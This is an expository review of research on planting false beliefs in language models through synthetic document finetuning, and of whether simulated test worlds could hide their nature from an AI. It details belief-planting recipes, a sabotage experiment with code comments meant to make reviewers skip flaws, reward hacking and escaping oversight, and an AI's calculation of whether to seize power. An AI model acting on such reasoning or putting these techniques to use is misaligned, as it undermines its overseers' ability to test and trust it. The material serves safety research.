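Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the method and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models. One of their claims was that cakes should bake at 450 °F, with frozen butter in the batter, instead of at 350 °F with soft butter. Planting it takes five steps:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
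2. Have a language model extract the key facts and list the kinds of document that might mention each one, such as a recipe, a textbook chapter or a news story.
3. Have it plan and write many documents of each kind, then criticise and revise them.
4. Train the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary pre-training text.
5. Test whether the model now believes the claim.

The first step matters because designers must decide what follows from a false claim. If gravity weakened faster with distance, for example, the Earth's year might change length, and documents that gave different lengths would make each other less believable.

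Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim. That makes 20 million tokens, which cost roughly 80 dollars to generate. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put the same short tag in front of every synthetic document. For those documents, the training program minimised

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | g, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

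This is the ordinary pre-training loss with the tag, g, placed before the document's tokens. The sum leaves out the tag's own tokens, so the model learns what tends to follow the tag but doesn't learn to write the tag itself. Models trained without the tag and the web pages brought up the planted claim where it was irrelevant. For example, a model taught a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for motor neurone disease, might mention the drug to someone asking about careers in health policy.

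Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see which features mattered. Documents worked much better when they agreed with the invented world and stated the claim plainly, but realism mattered much less. Replacing invented experts with real, respected institutions made no difference, which is surprising given earlier findings that models learn more from reliable sources. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but used the claim much less when reasoning about distant subjects.

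### Which false claims a model accepts

Wang and colleagues sorted their claims by plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training text ended, so nothing in that text contradicted them. Others contradicted recent news. One was that Saudi Arabia was among twelve countries bidding for the 2034 World Cup, when it was the only bidder. The last group included the cake recipe, a law of gravity with the wrong exponent, and the claim that the answers to sums depend on where you are.

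Two of the tests used multiple-choice questions and a third used open-ended questions. In the hardest test, the model read descriptions of the true world and the false world, and had to reason about which was more likely. SDF planted all but the most implausible claims, and scores on the hardest test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

The results for gravity depended on how the researchers asked. The documents had replaced Newton's inverse square law with

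F = G m₁m₂ / r³

so that doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. Given a physics problem, Haiku used the false law. When it read both descriptions, it recognised that the square law was correct. A maker who tested it only with physics problems would have concluded that the planting had worked.

Wang and colleagues found that belief in the most implausible claims was about the same in three Claude models of increasing ability. Slocum and colleagues later tried SDF on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models believed the planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. These results might encourage makers, although all the models tested are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

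### Three tests of depth

A model can repeat a claim without relying on it for anything. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, meaning how far a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with two methods that need less computation.

The first was prompting. Claude wrote 20 instructions for each claim, all as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second was direct editing, which changes the parameters that seem to store a fact. Part of a network works rather like a lookup table W. Given a list of numbers k that stands for "the best temperature for baking a cake", it returns a list v that stands for "350 °F". The editing program looks for a change Δ such that

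(W + Δ)k = v′

where v′ stands for "450 °F".

For the first test of depth, the researchers checked whether models used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and SDF both passed this test for most claims. Direct editing usually failed, often teaching the model one consequence of a claim but not the others. Slocum and colleagues note that direct editing suits simple pairs, such as a country and its capital, better than a story with many parts.

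The second test was whether the model would keep the planted claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue with it for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave the claim up. SDF models mostly kept it unless it was among the least plausible, and sometimes used details from the invented world to argue for it.

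Giving a model more time to reason did little to weaken planted beliefs either. The researchers planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens. The models switched between the planted claim and the true one partway through their reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. In one answer, the model noted that 350 °F was common advice but still chose 450 °F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training may not have taught these models to question what they believe. If so, the result is weak evidence about future models that have learned to do this.

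In the third test, the researchers looked inside the network with a probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. It classified most planted claims as true, whether they came from SDF or only from a prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompted models had abandoned many of the same claims under pressure. For a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they hadn't planted. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. This probe should have detected planted falsehoods if the network stored them in some recognisable way.

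| Kind of claim | Example | Behaviour after SDF | Harder probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Holds up well | Detected none |
| Recent event in the training text | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Holds up well | Missed three of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly holds up | Detected |
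| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Gives way under scrutiny | Detected |

The probe's success with the lower rows doesn't prove that the model disbelieved those claims. The probe may have detected some other oddity of the synthetic documents, which used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The researchers could see the effect of this wording without a probe, since a model asked whether it had any surprising beliefs often stated the planted claim. Still, the harder probe had to classify planted truths as true and planted falsehoods as false, so it couldn't have succeeded just by detecting synthetic material.

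Makers can partly predict which false claims can be planted successfully. Before planting any, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in later success on most of their measures. SDF therefore works best on false claims that the original model already rates as relatively probable. A maker can plant invented news from last month fairly easily, but has much more trouble planting false laws of physics. Slocum and colleagues planted only isolated factual claims, and they note that they did not study larger systems of connected beliefs or beliefs about values.

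### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether SDF depends on deceiving the model about where the documents came from. They opened every document with a warning that somebody had inserted it "into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In another version, the warning also listed the untrue parts of the document.

The warnings weakened belief only in the claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The more plausible claims took hold almost as well as before. The models understood the warnings, since they readily said such a document was not trustworthy when the researchers asked. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF before planting the claims, but it believed them just as much.

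The way training works makes this result less surprising. A model that has stored the claim will predict the rest of the document better, whatever the first sentence said. Training doesn't require the model to judge the document before learning from it. Developers may therefore have more power over a model in training than in conversation, where it can reason about what it reads. But they may also teach a falsehood by accident if they keep a false document in the training data, even with a label saying that it is false.

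One kind of warning did work when the researchers trained the model on synthetic conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true, and when the researchers later removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the claims. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary, truthful character. The same instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but didn't reliably prevent it. A system might therefore resist planted beliefs if it treated the training as a performance, but in these experiments the model resisted fully only when the researchers told it to pretend.

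### One model that believes whatever a tag says

SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim its designers typed into a special tag. If this worked perfectly, designers could change what a system takes to be real just by editing the text in the tag.

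The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects and had language models write documents for each fact. During training, they put each document after a tag containing its fact and computed the loss only on the document. The model could learn from this a general habit of writing as though the tag's contents were true. The researchers added some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

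They then put facts in the tag that the model had never seen in training. An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9 per cent of the time. After training on 100 facts, the rate was 65 per cent, and after 10,000 it was 86 per cent. A straight line through the last two points, with n as the number of training facts, is

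belief rate ≈ 0.65 + 0.105 log₁₀(n / 100)

so each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since a rate can't exceed 100 per cent, but it suggests that the model was learning a general skill and not just a list. Given the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, for example, the model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023 and presented the founding date as something it remembered.

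Models gave up these beliefs under pushback more often than models trained by ordinary SDF on the one fact being tested. The researchers asked each model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references contradicted its answer. The evidence of belief was also weaker in the larger Qwen3.6-27B than in the small model. The larger model acted on the tagged fact about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt. It seems mostly to have followed the tag as an instruction.

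To discourage this, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the small model only when it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag. Its belief rates rose and matched those of ordinary SDF on some tests. But the criteria for the reward were almost the same as those for measuring belief, and the researchers warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

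They therefore looked for evidence that the reward had not directly shaped. A tool called the Jacobian lens multiplies the activations partway through a network by a table of numbers that approximates their effect on the final layer, then converts the result into words the model is disposed to output, including words that never appear in its answer. When the original model processed a false claim in the tag, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In the trained models, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true claims. This makes it less likely that the trained models represented the false claims as false internally, although they could have done so in a form that counting such words would miss.

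### Damage to the sense of what is real

A maker who plants one falsehood usually wants the rest of the model's beliefs to stay as they were. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports a side effect called reality drift, in which SDF makes a model more inclined to think that fictional and invented things exist. The measure is simple. Researchers ask whether something is real or fictional and record p(e), the probability that the model calls thing e real. Sutradhar and Roger, who used the same method, summarised the results as

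separation = mean p(e) for real things − mean p(e) for fictional things

A perfect judge would score 1, and a model that couldn't tell the difference would score 0. Some of the fictional items were famous, like Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, like a river called the Ondari.

The drift can be large. The experiments in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used versions of Qwen3-14B that had been trained through SDF to have hidden behavioural quirks. The table shows the probability these models assigned to nonexistent things being real, with and without a tag in front of the training documents. In "grafted" models, the new belief was transplanted from another saved version of the model instead of being trained in directly.

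| Method | Famous fictional things | Invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training, no tag | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| Direct training, with tag | 25.7% | 27.7% |
| Grafted, no tag | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Grafted, with tag | 16.0% | 9.7% |

Ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF) lost the original model's separation between real and invented entities. One likely cause is that synthetic documents present many invented people and institutions as real, so the model learns that an unfamiliar name in a confident paragraph probably belongs to something that exists. Sutradhar and Roger's method, which also ties each document to a tag, kept most of the separation. The tag gives the model a way to apply what it learned about unfamiliar names only to similar documents.

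This kind of damage affects how a model tells the real from the fictional in general. A maker who wanted an agent to accept a staged world might welcome it, but an agent that accepts anything will also accept things its maker doesn't want it to. Standard tests of ability may not reveal the problem. Sutradhar and Roger found that all their models scored about the same as the original on three such tests.

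False facts seem to spread less widely than that. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes on Llama 3 8B and found that unrelated control beliefs stayed largely stable compared with beliefs closer to the planted one. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar pattern in political opinions. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations changed most on direct political questions and less on less related ones, though the training still affected their performance on a task that measured gender bias. Makers can therefore expect a planted belief to affect mainly related beliefs, but they can't rule out effects elsewhere.

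### A planted belief that later training ignored

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that a planted belief can pass the usual tests and still fail to guide what the model learns next. They started from emergent misalignment, in which models trained on programming tasks that reward cheating may go on to cooperate with malicious users or try to escape oversight. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable here largely prevents this. Jose and Stastny wanted to get the same protection from a belief the model already held when training began.

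Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view in debate, and judged examples of its own cheating more leniently. The planting had worked by the behavioural measures that Slocum and colleagues used. The researchers then trained the model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating.

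The model learned to cheat in nearly every attempt, as expected, but the planted belief gave it no protection. On an average of ten measures of misconduct, four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance that the four highest scores would all belong to the runs with documents is one in the number of ways to choose four runs from nine:

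p = 1 / C(9, 4) = 1/126 ≈ 0.008

The documents probably made matters worse. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct, even though every one presented cheating as harmless.

In a second experiment, however, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions previously unconnected to it, and models that later learned to cheat also adopted those opinions. At this scale, then, SDF could add a new association but couldn't reliably override an old one. The planted belief here was partly about values, so the result may not carry over to claims about golf or concrete. But a maker who keeps training a system after planting a belief can't rely on a good score from before the further training.

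### Slanted text in deployed models

A government that controls newspapers can influence a model without writing 40,000 documents about one claim, because developers already collect some of those newspapers' text for training. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of Chinese state-coordinated media in an open collection of Chinese training text. Commercial models had also memorised phrases typical of that media. When the researchers trained an open model further on such text to test whether it could cause bias, the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable.

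Commercial models also gave more favourable answers to political questions about China when asked in Chinese than in English. With SDF, by contrast, Slocum and colleagues planted claims using only English documents and found them equally strong in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. One possible reason is that the laboratory documents all supported a single claim, while a commercial model learns from competing accounts in several languages and can match each account to its language. State media may therefore substantially influence what a model says to readers of one language without giving it a settled belief.

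A developer could try to remove the competing accounts. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, announced a plan to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then to retrain it on the result. This would resemble synthetic document finetuning applied to a whole training set. In principle it could be more powerful, because training is more likely to instil a claim that appears often and that nothing else in the data contradicts. But the result would depend on what Grok classified as an error, and the rewriting would introduce Grok's own mistakes and preferences into millions of passages that no person at the company would check.

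The results so far don't show whether xAI's plan to train Grok on a rewritten corpus can work. The company released Grok 4 less than three weeks after the announcement, which left very little time to rewrite a corpus and train a model on it. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, but its existence doesn't show what a model trained on it would believe. Changes in what Grok says can also have other causes. When its account on X praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions in the software around the model, not the model itself. Anyone using a chatbot's statements to judge the effect of a rewritten corpus first has to rule out such instructions as the cause.

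### Believing and playing along

Researchers have difficulty telling whether a model believes a claim or is only pretending to, because the answers can be identical in both cases. Slocum and colleagues showed this by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a false description was true. It scored well on open questions and multiple-choice questions, so neither test can establish belief. Its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, while models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) did much better under the same instruction. This is good evidence that SDF does more than make a model pretend, but a model that kept pretending under scrutiny would also pass this test.

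A model can also act on a claim that it recognises as false. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in its code, and used SDF to plant the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment telling them to ignore it. As the researchers intended, the model sometimes added such comments, which could have exposed its sabotage. Yet in their strictest test of belief, where the model compared the true and false descriptions directly, it nearly always recognised the claim as false. Simply stating the claim in the prompt also led the model to add the comments.

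Scoring choices also change the result. Slocum and colleagues left ambiguous answers out of their calculation, while Sutradhar and Roger counted every answer. If a model gives 40 answers that fit the falsehood, 10 that fit the truth and 50 that are unclear, the first method gives a belief rate of 80 per cent and the second gives 40 per cent. The AI judges that sort the answers can also be too lenient. Sutradhar and Roger print examples of answers judged to show belief without citing the prompt. In one, about the false fact that Mark Zuckerberg invented the programming language Python in 2015, the model's reasoning includes the phrase "as per the given account". A person who said that would not sound convinced, though the judge may have accepted it because the question used similar words.

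Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which is to train a model to tell its planted beliefs from its true ones. If it can't learn to, it may have no hidden knowledge of the difference to act on. The harder probe that Slocum and colleagues used is a step towards this test, and only the most plausible claims passed it.

The uncertainty is greatest for claims about the model itself. Sutradhar and Roger tried using their tag to change whether a model thought it was being tested, and found no clear advantage over putting the same text in an ordinary prompt. They measured only changes in the model's behaviour, and don't claim that it believed the tag's description of its situation, because it may just have been going along with what it was told.

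## Whether a system could work out that its world was constructed

Developers can tell a model that nobody is testing it, but they have trouble finding out whether it believes them. Premise 4 of the argument is that a system won't later work out that the picture of the world its makers gave it is false. Cannell's simulated test worlds would support this premise by leaving out the idea of a simulation, so that the system wouldn't consider whether it was being tested.

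### Agents with no word for "computer"

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* calls these worlds simboxes, short for simulation sandboxes. An agent is born in one, grows up among other agents, and normally dies there. The most advanced worlds would usually be fantasy settings, with magic instead of technology. Cannell wants to know how inventive the agents are, and magic can provide hard puzzles without giving the agents computers. In the final test, one agent becomes powerful enough to choose between two endings. It can give up its own life to bring all the others back, or rule the world forever without them. Human judges score the choice, and the agents never learn the score.

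Cannell argues that agents raised in a simulation would be far less likely than we are to notice that they live in one. They would lack the words "computation" and "simulation". Their senses would have developed in the simulated world, so a cartoonish tree would look normal to them. Cannell thinks an agent raised in a cartoon world would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we would have to accept one with four dimensions of space.

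Intelligence wouldn't make up for the agents' lack of knowledge. Cannell thinks that if Albert Einstein or John von Neumann had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Pythagoras or Plato, and more likely a farmer. People today have inherited the knowledge of about 100 billion lives, and philosophers have argued about simulations for decades, yet nobody has found evidence that settles whether we are in one. The agents would have to find such evidence while knowing much less than we do.

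A footnote makes the village example less reassuring. In it, Cannell concedes that Plato vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world and that the Gnostics, members of ancient religious sects, believed in an early equivalent, though none of them had seen a computer. They could hardly have broken out of a simulation, but Cannell's test fails if an agent merely suspects that someone is watching. Cannell also wrote in 2010, in the discussion under *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, that we are probably in a simulation ourselves. That belief rests on a general argument about simulations rather than on any flaw in our world, so removing every flaw from a simulated world wouldn't stop an agent from reaching the same conclusion, though keeping out the idea of computers might.

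### Why a god would spoil the test

Cannell worries more about agents that come to believe in a judging god than about agents that discover their world was constructed. An agent that expects to be rewarded after death for kindness has as much reason to fake kindness as one that knows about the test. Humans have repeatedly arrived at beliefs like this, and Cannell remarks that our world, if it is a simbox, seems poorly designed.

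Designers could try to raise atheists, but Cannell thinks atheism is uncommon in societies without science. They could also write a religion whose god rewards something other than kindness. Cannell's example is the Aztec afterlife, which had a special paradise for people who drowned or were killed by lightning. An agent with that belief wouldn't expect kindness to be rewarded in the afterlife, so its kindness would still be evidence about its values.

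Cannell's earlier post, from 2010, included the option of a world with a fake deity called Omega, who would work miracles, issue moral decrees, and promise heaven or threaten hell. This might make the agents behave well, but the designer couldn't use the same world to find out how they would behave without Omega.

*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a proposal from June 2023, suggests an indifferent god instead, who builds worlds for pleasure, looks in every 500 years or so for ideas, and offers no afterlife. The agents might read this on a mountain shaped like the text. They would then have no motive to please their creator. But they would know that somebody had built their world, that other worlds existed, and that the builder sometimes watched, so an agent that began to doubt the god's indifference would already know the rest of the truth.

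In his review *LOVE in a simbox* (2022), Peter McCluskey finds Cannell's worry overdone. He suspects that Cannell expects AIs to be more like humans than they will be, and thinks that a religion like Christianity needs a larger population than would be practical to simulate. That may be true of organised religion, but a single agent's private belief can spoil its test. An agent in a simbox that can't explain where it came from might well guess, correctly, that somebody made it.

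### What a fast mind could infer from very little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote *That Alien Message* (2008) to argue against the idea that a mind with little data must remain ignorant. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, about one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The flickering stops about seven weeks later, after 4,194,304 signals.

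Scientists notice that each group of 32 signals resembles the group before it, and that the whole pattern nearly repeats every 16,384 signals. They conclude that they have received a grid of some kind, 512 cells wide. After years of scrutiny, two theories remain: the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that all change according to a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show new students only the first 32 of the 256 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the rest. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 signals are consistent with small movements in the five-dimensional space, but not with any of the leading automaton theories.

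The grids turn out to be frames of a film. People gradually work out the physics of the universe it shows, and become reasonably sure that their own universe is a simulation running on a computer there. They also infer that the senders aren't very bright, since the senders are using the film to patiently try to teach humans the word "rock". The humans in the story correspond to an AI, and the senders to us.

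Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from finite data, but thinks people imagine it to be far lower than it is. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. So n bits can at best pick out one possibility from

N = 2ⁿ

equally likely ones. In the simulated town where lamp-posts jumped, the staged account started with odds of about a million to one against it, and 20 ideal bits would make up for that. The first grid has over four million bits. Most of them repeat what came before, but even a small fraction would be far more than 20.

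Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. A computational physicist, titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), disputes this. Newton's law says that two apples attract each other, but for apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the force is only

F = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

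By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational pull between two apples. (The article's figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A film of two falling apples would therefore suggest that apples don't attract each other. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and purpose-built apparatus to measure such an attraction in the eighteenth century. Extra frames wouldn't help much, because the two-thousandth shows almost nothing that the first twenty didn't.

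titotal reveals that the article's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer-generated, and that the programs that generated them contained no law of gravity. A superintelligence that had deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong. This should encourage makers who want to hide the physics of the outside world, since an agent's experiments can test only the rules its makers gave it. But titotal says that an AI in this position would have to take seriously the possibility that its world is a simulation. An agent can suspect that there is an outside world without having any idea what it is like, and that suspicion is enough to undermine premise 4.

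Cannell replied to Yudkowsky in 2010 that the story depends on the senders' film. If the makers put information into a world only when they build it, no film ever arrives. That answers the story, but the world itself is still evidence about whoever built it. Chalmers expected a superintelligence to find traces of design for that reason. One of Cannell's readers similarly objected that only a very simple starting point would look undesigned, and that running a world from there to the rise of a civilisation would take too much computation. Makers would have to take shortcuts, and the inhabitants could find the traces. Cannell replied that the inhabitants' eyes wouldn't be sharp enough to see them. That may be true, but the inhabitants could build instruments, as people built microscopes, to see what their eyes can't.

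### Three marks of a real world

Some AI researchers have a different plan for simulations. They would train an AI in a small simulated world, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times. When the AI reached the real world, it might mistake that world for another test and behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise this plan in "What if we make it think it's in a simulation?", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

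This plan and Cannell's raise different questions, though people often treat them as the same. Cannell wants an agent inside a simulation not to detect it. This plan requires an AI outside every simulation to remain unsure that it is outside, and most of what Soares says is about this requirement. An AI that can't detect a simulation from inside can still be sure that it is outside once it is, just as people seldom notice that they are dreaming but seldom doubt that they are awake when they are.

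Yudkowsky and Soares describe three signs by which an AI could recognize the real world. First, the real world is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist. It has laws of physics and intelligent primates that could plausibly have produced the AI, and far more computing power than the AI uses. Second, it responds as only a vast world could. If a superintelligent AI made a trade on the stock market, a billion trades by human-level minds might follow within a day, and the makers of a simulation could hardly fake the effect of the AI's trade on them all. Third, the real world's laws are so simple that it looks like a complete world rather than a video game with an AI added.

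A calculation shows how such evidence would work against the plan. Suppose the makers have moved an AI through nine simulations, and that it starts by treating the tenth world as equally likely to be any of the ten. The odds that it is outside are then 1 to 9. If it observes something L times more likely in the real world than in a simulation, the odds become

odds(outside) = L / 9

When L is 1,000, the odds are 111 to 1, so the AI is more than 99 per cent sure. The makers therefore have to keep L close to 1, which means the real world mustn't look special. OpenAI's robot team managed this for the weight of a cube by simulating cubes both lighter and heavier than the real one. Nobody can do the same for the size of the world, because a simulated world can't contain more computing power than the computer that runs it.

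Simple laws are less convincing as a sign of reality, because they are good evidence only when the world is also large. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, has rules that fit into a few sentences, and anyone can run it on a laptop. But nobody can run a Game of Life large enough to produce an intelligent inhabitant. Simulating a rich world from simple laws takes a great deal of computation, and a simulation that uses much less needs many special rules for what to leave out.

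These marks are much less useful to an agent that has never been outside its world. It has no other world to compare with its own, and it may not know how large a world ought to be. McCluskey points out that people don't fully understand their own origins, and that this isn't what makes some of them wonder whether they live in a simulation. The designers of a simbox could also supply an origin story that relied on magic. People can't tell real stock price movements from fake ones unless they have studied real ones, and McCluskey thinks an agent in a simbox wouldn't have the computing power to do much better.

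### Why a fake can cost more than a check

A suspicious agent can choose what to check, whereas its makers have to get everything right. Suppose it remembers n details of its world. The number of pairs that could contradict each other is

n(n − 1) / 2

The details of a real world agree without anyone arranging it, but the makers of a constructed world have to keep its details consistent. With 1,000 details, there are 499,500 pairs that could contradict each other. The agent needs to find only one contradiction, and it can choose which details to compare long after the makers have supplied them.

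Checking can also take less work than faking, because some answers are much easier to recognise than to find. A jigsaw that took a week to complete can be checked at a glance. If a simulated world appears to contain vast resources, its makers must do the work those resources would do, or the agent may notice that the work is missing. Money and computing power therefore matter more than cleverness. In 2010, one of Cannell's readers felt sure of not living in a simulation written by anyone less intelligent than the reader. When somebody asked about less intelligent beings with very fast computers, the reader agreed that the claim held only where computing resources were noticeably limited.

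The makers could avoid this work by altering the agent instead of the world, so that it remembered a successful check that never took place. Soares concedes that they could deceive even a superintelligence this way in principle. But they would have to find and falsify every thought related to the truth, and keep doing so as the agent learned to think in new ways. Soares argues that anyone who could control a mind this well could build an AI that didn't need deceiving.

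That last step is doubtful, because detecting one kind of thought may be easier than giving a mind good aims, just as a censor can cross out every mention of a strike without being able to write a good newspaper. The rest of the argument has some experimental support. Synthetic document finetuning worked worst on claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, and a false belief about the size of the world would contradict much of what a capable AI knew.

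### Where each side depends on the size of the mind

Cannell's case relies on the agents being limited. In another footnote, Cannell concedes that a superintelligence with enormous computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime. Cannell answers that this would take about as much computing power as human civilisation has, which the makers would almost certainly notice, and that human-level AI will come first. This is a reasonable defence of early tests, but Cannell also wants to raise the most promising agents slightly above human level in some respects, to see how they use power. According to the 2010 post, AIs become harder to monitor and more likely to detect flaws as they speed up. Secrecy is therefore least reliable with the most capable agents, which are also the ones that most need testing.

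Even human-level agents might have better clues than Cannell's villager, because hardware limits could force them to share memories. Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. Cannell suggests spreading 100 copies of a mind over 100 worlds, where each would learn almost 100 times as fast as expected, and adds that memories from the other copies might reach an agent as dreams. An agent that consistently dreamed of other worlds, and woke up knowing things it had never learned in its own, would have reason to suspect that its world wasn't the only one.

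Soares's and Yudkowsky's arguments have the opposite weakness, because their examples rely on minds with almost no limits. In *That Alien Message*, half a billion years pass for the humans during three of the senders' days, so human civilisation runs about 60 billion times as fast as the senders'. Yudkowsky compares even that civilisation with Solomonoff induction, a method of weighing every possible program that no computer can carry out. McCluskey thinks it is time to stop worrying about an AI that becomes godlike inside a simulation, because intelligence has turned out to need a lot of computing power, and the makers decide how much an agent gets.

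Both sides could be right, because they are considering different kinds of mind. A mind of village size might spend its whole life in a simbox without suspecting anything, and a superintelligence might recognise the real world within a day. Neither argument shows how capable a mind between these two would have to be to tell the difference.

Cannell can avoid most of Soares's objections, because the agents in a simbox don't usually leave it. The makers would choose the best design and train a new copy of it in the real world, where nobody needs to deceive it. However, the new copy would not be the mind they tested. It would share the old one's design but learn from different data, and data has a large effect on how a system turns out. Under the 2023 proposal, the makers would instead release the agent that passed the test. The proposal lists seven possible failures, including that the agent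 behaved well only because of a religious belief that it then lost, and that it resents its makers for having lied to it.

### Realism against secrecy

McCluskey is fairly confident that researchers could keep an AI from breaking out of a simbox if that were their top priority. But they also want the test to be informative. A small village is probably enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but researchers can't see how an agent treats outsiders if its world has none. Larger societies need more computing power and give an agent more to investigate.

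Ambition is harder to test. An agent that wants little in a world with few resources might be far more ambitious in ours. To test for this, the makers would need a world that seemed to offer resources on an astronomical scale. If the agent tried to use a planet's worth of computing power, the simulation couldn't provide it. McCluskey expects that the software would probably shut down at that point, which would end the test just as the agent began to act on its ambition. If the test continued instead, the agent would have discovered the limits of its world.

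Cannell would save computing power by simulating only what an agent is observing, as video games do. The computing power needed would then depend mainly on the number of observers and hardly at all on the apparent size of the world. The learned simulator of Minecraft worked in a similar way, and it retained the contents of a chest for only about ten seconds. Better software will retain such details for longer, but whatever it generates on demand still has to agree with everything the agent has already seen.

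The people in a simbox are another difficulty. A commenter on McCluskey's review objected that a useful test needs intelligent, humanlike neighbours, which nobody knew how to make. Language models can now play such characters, and Cannell had suggested that the simplest simbox could be a text adventure narrated by one. But a language model has usually learned from human writing, which is full of computers, film sets and practical jokes, so an innkeeper in a medieval village might use a figure of speech that only makes sense to someone who has seen a screen. Filtering the model's training data would reduce the risk, but McCluskey wonders how much fiction people would have to write with security in mind to replace the literature they left out.

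### Teaching AIs that someone outside is watching

Even an AI that is almost sure it has reached the real world might behave well in case it is wrong. Let p be the probability it gives to being in a simulation, G what it would gain by seizing power in the real world, and C what it would lose if simulators punished it. It also has to consider what simulators would punish. Let q₊ be the chance that they punish seizing power, and q₋ the chance that they punish holding back. The AI has reason to hold back if

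p(q₊ − q₋)C > (1 − p)G

If the AI knows that its own developers run the simulations, q₊ is close to 1 and q₋ is close to 0. Even if the odds are 111 to 1 that it is outside a simulation, it should then hold back if it would lose more than 111 times what it stands to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a superintelligence might wonder about simulators beyond our universe, but they see no reason why such beings would care how it treats us. For all the AI knows, they would object if it spared us. In that case q₊ and q₋ are equal, the left-hand side is zero, and doubt about reality doesn't restrain the AI.

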